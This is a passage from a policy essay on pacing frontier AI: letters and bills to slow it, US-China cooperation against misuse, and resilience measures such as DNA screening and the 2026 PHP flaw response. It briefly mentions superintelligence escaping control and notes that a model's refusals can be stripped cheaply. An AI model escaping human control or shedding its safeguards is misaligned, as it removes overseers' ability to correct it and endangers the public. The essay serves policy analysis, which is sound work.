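On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a much more modest request called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed it on the first day, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies officially endorsed it. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

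The signatories feared that AI systems able to automate AI research would improve faster than people could understand or control them. In their open letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

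They wanted governments involved because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers while its competitors continue, so the danger hardly falls. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Earlier in 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each expressed support for slowing or pausing AI if others did the same, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In 2023, according to the same press release, more than 1,000 people called for a pause of at least six months, but the companies did not stop.

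Such conditional promises mean little until someone can check whether the others are slowing down. To enforce even a modest limit on the pace of AI development, governments would need ways to inspect chips and training runs, so the 2026 letter is closer to MIRI's treaty than its mild request suggests. But the signatories could agree to build those tools without agreeing on when to use them.

State legislators went further in September, when the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked companies to coordinate a slower pace themselves. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

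A California bill, SB 27, might slow AI development without stopping it. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 8 December. It would apply to companies that have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 2027, they could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier research, including training. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they could sell and test a new model once it was finished but would have to wait before using it to automate their own research.

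The waiting period is a sensible response to recursive self-improvement, because it gives outsiders time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development. But a company that doubles its total computing power can double its research while keeping research at the same percentage of the total. Inspectors would also need to tell whether an employee is using a model for research or to repair a product.

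### Lost benefits, rivals and enforcement powers

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the Sanders and Casar bill "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for American families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, and MIRI's treaty would allow specialised medical AI. Allowing specialised AI would preserve some of the medical benefits but not all of them, since a better general model might find a treatment that neither a specialised system nor an older chatbot could. Patients who died during a long pause would not benefit from treatments found after it.

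President Trump rejects a halt because he regards AI as a race with China. At the United Nations in September, he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America's lead. Supporters of a halt reply that nobody wins if the first superintelligence escapes control. This argument would persuade a government only if it believed control would fail. Otherwise, it might prefer a small chance of disaster to a rival's permanent dominance.

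This objection applies more strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill than to the treaty, because American companies would have to stop before China agreed to anything. The bill would direct officials to seek international agreements and use export controls, but neither would guarantee that China would pause too. When critics raised this, Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments. That supports binding rules at home but doesn't address what would happen if Chinese companies continued.

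Enforcement could also concentrate a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers and the gathering of chips in monitored facilities. They reply that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would threaten freedom much more. This comparison is persuasive to someone who expects a controllable superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see the surveillance as a definite harm accepted to avoid a speculative one.

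The American bill would create similar risks on a smaller scale. A department with the power to define "advanced" AI could act as abruptly as officials did against Anthropic in June, but with a stronger legal basis. Public criteria and quick court review would reduce these risks, and international control would make it harder for one government to use the rules against its own critics.

### Why advocates worry less about open-weight models

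For people whose main fear is superintelligence, the most capable closed models are a more immediate problem than open-weight models. Closed models reach each new level of capability first, so a system that escapes control would probably appear inside a leading company before anyone could download an equivalent. Limits on frontier training would address that danger even if they did nothing about existing open models. Worldwide limits would also restrict developers of the next generation of open-weight models.

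This reasoning is much weaker for a national pause. If only American companies stopped, Chinese open-weight developers could match today's closed models within months and then pass them. Everyone would have access to the most capable models, and American defenders would lose the better tools they now use to find flaws first.

Even a worldwide halt would not solve the present misuse problem. Criminals could keep using GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than the treaty's limits. But a halt would give defenders time to catch up with a fixed set of dangerous models. Scher and colleagues favour strengthening defences but doubt that this can replace a halt, because some attacks, including those with biological weapons, may remain much easier to carry out than to stop.

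### Narrower talks about criminals and terrorists

The United States and China could cooperate against criminals and terrorists, who threaten both, without agreeing to stop building AI. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts for unofficial talks on AI and security. Participants can explore proposals that officials are not ready to make, including cooperation against misuse, but they cannot commit either government.

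Official agreements have been rare and narrow. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The summit, held about two weeks after the American security agencies' accusations about distillation, ended without a formal AI agreement.

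A planned line for reporting AI incidents would require less of the American and Chinese governments than inspections would. If a criminal group used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, for example, American officials could tell Beijing which model the attackers used and how. China could then warn its own hospitals and ask the developer to help investigate. Cooperation could later extend to safety tests and limits on publication, which would require more from both governments.

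| Possible step | What each government would disclose | What it would enforce at home |
|---|---|---|
| Incident line | Serious attacks, the model involved and the method | Prompt reports from AI companies and, for closed models, closure of attackers' accounts |
| Shared safety testing | Results on hacking and biological weapons, without the secret test questions | Tests before release |
| Limits on open weights | Which models had exceeded an agreed danger level | A power to stop publication |

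Even a report about one incident could be sensitive. It might reveal a weakness in a power grid or how intelligence officers had traced an attack, and the government receiving it might have hackers of its own. The two sides would probably have to begin with cases that threatened both of them, or with flaws that had already been fixed. They would also need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, or each could stay silent when its own companies were at fault.

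Limits on open weights would do the most to prevent misuse, but China would give up more because its companies publish the leading open-weight models. It might want something in return, such as easier access to chips. The United States would also struggle to carry out its part of an agreement. China's draft export rules would let officials stop an open release, but a similar American law could violate the First Amendment.

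An agreement between the two governments would not bind developers elsewhere, such as the French company Mistral, which also publishes model weights. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, addressed the wider problem in Lopez Conte's November 2026 study of open-source AI and international security. UNIDIR can inform all UN members, including those that only use other countries' models, but it cannot make them act.

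The UN Security Council can impose rules on every state, and it has done so against a similar threat. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A comparable resolution on AI could require states to investigate misuse and to make developers test models before publishing them. The United States and China would both have to accept it, since each can veto a resolution, and many smaller states would need help carrying out the tests.

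## Preparing society for AI that has already spread

No treaty or ban can recall GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but societies can build resilience, the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from misuse of such models. Supporters of resilience disagree about whether it should accompany limits on release or largely replace them. In October 2026, dangerous flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, tested these defences in practice.

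### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Withholding weights, controlling chips and training models to refuse requests all act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, taking as given which models exist and who has them. The distinction is similar to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

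Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to trick someone into giving access to secret files.

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details private, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- **Defence** assumes that the emails arrive. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
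- **Remedy** assumes that the criminal has the files and sells them to a foreign government. False documents planted among the real ones would make the files less useful. Weapons also take know-how that nobody has written down, so officials can discourage experienced engineers from working for the buyer.

These measures work whichever model wrote the emails, and they combine well, because each reduces a different part of the total:

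expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate, and remedy halves the cost of each success, the expected damage falls to $2.5 million.

This calculation is less reassuring for a pandemic virus, where one successful attempt may be too many and any remedy comes after people have died. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some damage may be irreversible, and note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They want adaptation to complement limits on models, and one of their nine recommendations is that companies release frontier systems in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt.

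### The argument against extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rely much more heavily on resilience in a 2026 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They had proposed it as a main defence a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the institute. The new essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including bans on selling some products.

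Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it meets three criteria:

1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of expected harm, not demonstrated harm.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools others might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

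The more criteria an intervention meets, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 export order against Fable 5, issued after they wrote, nearly meets all three. California's SB 53 meets the first two only mildly, and a legislature passed it. They rate chip export controls as modest on the scale and voluntary testing before release as low.

The criteria do not separate resilience from restriction as neatly as the essay implies. Kapoor and Narayanan support better screening of synthetic DNA orders, but legally required screening would also be precautionary and would burden companies and scientists who had done nothing wrong. It is easier to defend mainly because the burden on honest customers is so small.

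Their main historical example is the US government's campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s. The government required export licences, proposed back doors so that officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. For years, American companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days by trying possible values on ordinary office computers. The government later relaxed the controls, and strong encryption made online banking and shopping possible. But in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export versions, which let attackers read supposedly secure traffic.

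This is good evidence that software spreads despite controls, and that controls can leave law-abiding people with worse protection. It is weaker evidence about how much damage AI would do without controls, because officials in the 1990s feared that encryption would hide crimes, whereas a model can help people commit them. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance, and that the government kept those new powers.

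They cite a closer parallel from 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the Oklahoma City bombing by proposing to make it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A similar rule for AI would punish someone who fine-tuned a model for a terrorist group and leave other developers alone, but it could deter only people who fear prison.

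### Why a single chokepoint is brittle

Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could undo nonproliferation, and the damage would be worse in a country that had neglected other defences. In the email example, if one of the three measures failed completely, the expected damage would rise from $2.5 million to $5 million. If a single measure had achieved the whole reduction, its failure would return the expected damage to $20 million.

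The difference between nonproliferation and society's defences is smaller in practice, because nonproliferation also has several parts, including chip controls, secure weights and safeguards, and a very capable model might weaken several of society's defences at once. But once an equally capable open-weight model is available, every part of nonproliferation becomes less useful, while most of society's defences remain as useful as before.

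Critics also ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Someone who accepts licences for closed models may next have to restrict open ones, then access over the internet, then the movement of researchers. The demand is reasonable, and some proposals meet it. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, specifies its computing limits and states that it would restrict research.

Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments' neglect of resilience on the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress must pass laws and provide money, agencies must work together, and somebody must get warnings and help to thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan think decades of added procedures and veto points have left the US government bad at this. Restricting a model needs only a decision by the president, and many people find it satisfying because the burden falls on the companies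 that created the risk.

That explanation also counts against their own proposal, which may fail if Washington can't carry out the ordinary policy it depends on. The Commerce Department's letter, by contrast, took effect the same evening. They concede that restricting access may help in the short run, but expect it to gain a few months at most.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called resilience the "most neglected" defence and said it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, but think people and organisations will change more slowly. They accept slowing change to gain useful time, but not to preserve the status quo for its own sake. Part of their case is that AI does much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. In their tests, expert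 reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. This weakness offers little protection in computer security, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack has worked.

### Biological defences

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments can make biological attacks harder without restricting AI, by controlling the materials and equipment that an attacker needs. Many large DNA suppliers already screen orders and customers voluntarily, and free screening software exists, so suppliers mostly need staff time to follow up suspicious orders. But screening still has large gaps. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

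US rules have been unstable. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. This condition did not cover private customers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

AI can also weaken screening. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software often missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The group ran its tests only on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

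DNA screening is also a chokepoint. Machines that let customers make DNA in their own laboratories could weaken it, much as cheaper training weakens chip controls. Screening therefore needs support from defences that work after an attack, beginning with early detection.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects results from sewage tests at more than 1,000 sites. Most of these tests look for particular known germs and could miss an unfamiliar one. To catch unfamiliar germs, *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington science and innovation policy think tank, recommended much wider use of metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. If infections double every three and a half days, a warning two weeks earlier would reach officials when the outbreak was a sixteenth of the size. But in 2025 the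 White House proposed cutting the sewage programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

Vaccines take even longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut that to 100 days, which requires factories, trial plans and tested vaccine designs to be ready in advance. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which developers can adapt faster than any other kind.

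The objection that defence costs more than attack is strongest in biology. A small group needs to succeed only once, while a government has to pay for laboratories, monitoring and factories every year, perhaps without ever using them. This spending is easier to justify because the same equipment helps against natural pandemics, but the American record in 2025 suggests that even this benefit is not enough to sustain funding.

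### Security help for hospitals, utilities and small organisations

Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about computer security, partly because defenders have already adapted to one large increase in automation. For years, free programs have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did because defenders knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were sometimes painful, and that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites. They treat AI mainly as a better tool for finding flaws, but Mythos Preview's largest advance was in exploiting them.

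The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tested how far AI can automate the work of defending software. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, competing systems found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 61 per cent, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Ordinary maintainers have a harder job, because they have to decide whether a repair will break somebody else's program and then persuade users to install it.

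*The Great Refactor*, another proposal from the Institute for Progress's 2025 collection, would remove many software flaws before anyone has to find them. It recommends using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030 in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors. This is a sensible use of AI because the work can begin without predicting which model attackers will have. Someone would still have to check that the new code did everything the old code did.

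Small organisations mostly need staff and money. A 2021 law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local government cybersecurity. Split equally among about 90,000 local governments, that is roughly $2,800 a year each, far less than one employee costs. In September 2025 the federal government stopped funding a centre that warned states and towns about attacks. Trump's June 2026 instruction to help small organisations get advanced models may be useful, but a hospital without security staff will struggle to act on what a model finds.

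Private funding could be much larger. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. When the foundation announced that sum in 2025, it also planned to use some of it for health research, so the share for defence against misuse may be much smaller.

Operators of power grids and water systems are also adding risk by adopting AI themselves. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the resulting dangers. A utility could get better at stopping outside attackers and still depend on a model that fails unexpectedly.

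### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a web server. According to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024 while working on the results of PHP's first outside security audit in years.

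At the time, nobody could show that an attacker could use the flaw, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team was small and made decisions by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months, and the foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

AI-assisted audits ended the delay. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that an OpenAI programme gave open-source projects access to non-public cybersecurity models. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under that programme on 30 July. Twelve days later, it reported that the problem from 2024 could give attackers control of a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports with making the full danger clear.

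The repair took another 71 days, and several paid staff eventually worked through weekends. The foundation had hired some of them only that summer. Large web hosts received the repair early and in confidence so they could protect many sites at once.

The secrecy failed just before the planned release on 22 October. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), rumours spread on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed more about the flaws. The foundation also accused the security company Chainguard of publishing the fix early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. Chainguard did not respond to a request for comment. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, and hundreds of websites went offline while their owners installed it. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) raises the possibility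 that the industry overreacted.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, before the rumours, so somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. By 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, but the only confirmed successes were on a researcher's decoy servers.

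Victims appeared within days. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, cites one security firm that had seen at least six successful attacks and another that blamed a Chinese group for breaching servers linked to the US government. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reported that the group's campaign had two dozen targets and described it as AI-enabled. The attacks were serious for the victims but fell far short of the mass break-ins that many experts had expected.

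Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the advance warning given to large hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, and the shutdowns probably helped too. The leak would have done much more damage if the flaws had been easier to exploit.

Many servers remain exposed. Of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000, or 15 per cent, used versions too old to receive the repair, according to a count cited in Greig's October report on the audits. The networking company Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get it. The repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left over from October.

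AI had meanwhile added to the maintainers' work. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Whittaker notes that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. For PHP, a few more paid developers in 2024 might have helped more than any restriction on a model, since they could have fixed the flaw before AI made it urgent.

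### Which defences still need a delay

The PHP repair also depended on defenders having a model that the public did not. For most of the 71 days, few attackers seem to have known about the flaws. If an equally capable open-weight model had been available in July, a criminal could have run the same audit and attacked as soon as it found a flaw. Other defences depend much less on restricting access to a model.

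| Defence | Work that can start now | What a delayed release would add |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Cover every supplier and check customers | Time to update the software against new AI designs |
| Disease monitoring | Test more sites and look for unknown germs | Little, unless the system is still being built |
| Vaccines | Prepare factories, designs and trial plans | Little, since a few months is too short to build capacity |
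| Backups and emergency plans | Practise running a hospital or utility without its network | Little |
| Repairing newly found software flaws | Hire maintainers and replace old code | A great deal, because defenders can search first |

For software, even a short delay can help. If defenders started searching on the first day, found a flaw like PHP's within 12 days and took 71 days to repair it, they would have about four months to install the fix at the present lag of six or seven months in hacking. With a three-month lag, they would have about a week. Toner's adaptation buffer could therefore be long enough for a well-staffed project but too short for a volunteer one.

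Developers of models for biology could create similar delays. Wittmann's group shared its results with DNA suppliers and waited for them to update their software before publishing, which was possible because a handful of suppliers could act quickly. Vaccines take far longer, so resilience is least able to replace nonproliferation when a model would substantially help people make a pandemic virus. Such a model would have to stay closed for years, until stronger defences existed.

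A delay doesn't protect a server whose owner never installs the patch. The owners of the 758,000 addresses running obsolete PHP need to replace it, but many may not know they have it. Hosting companies could find those customers and move them to supported versions without waiting for Congress or the next model.
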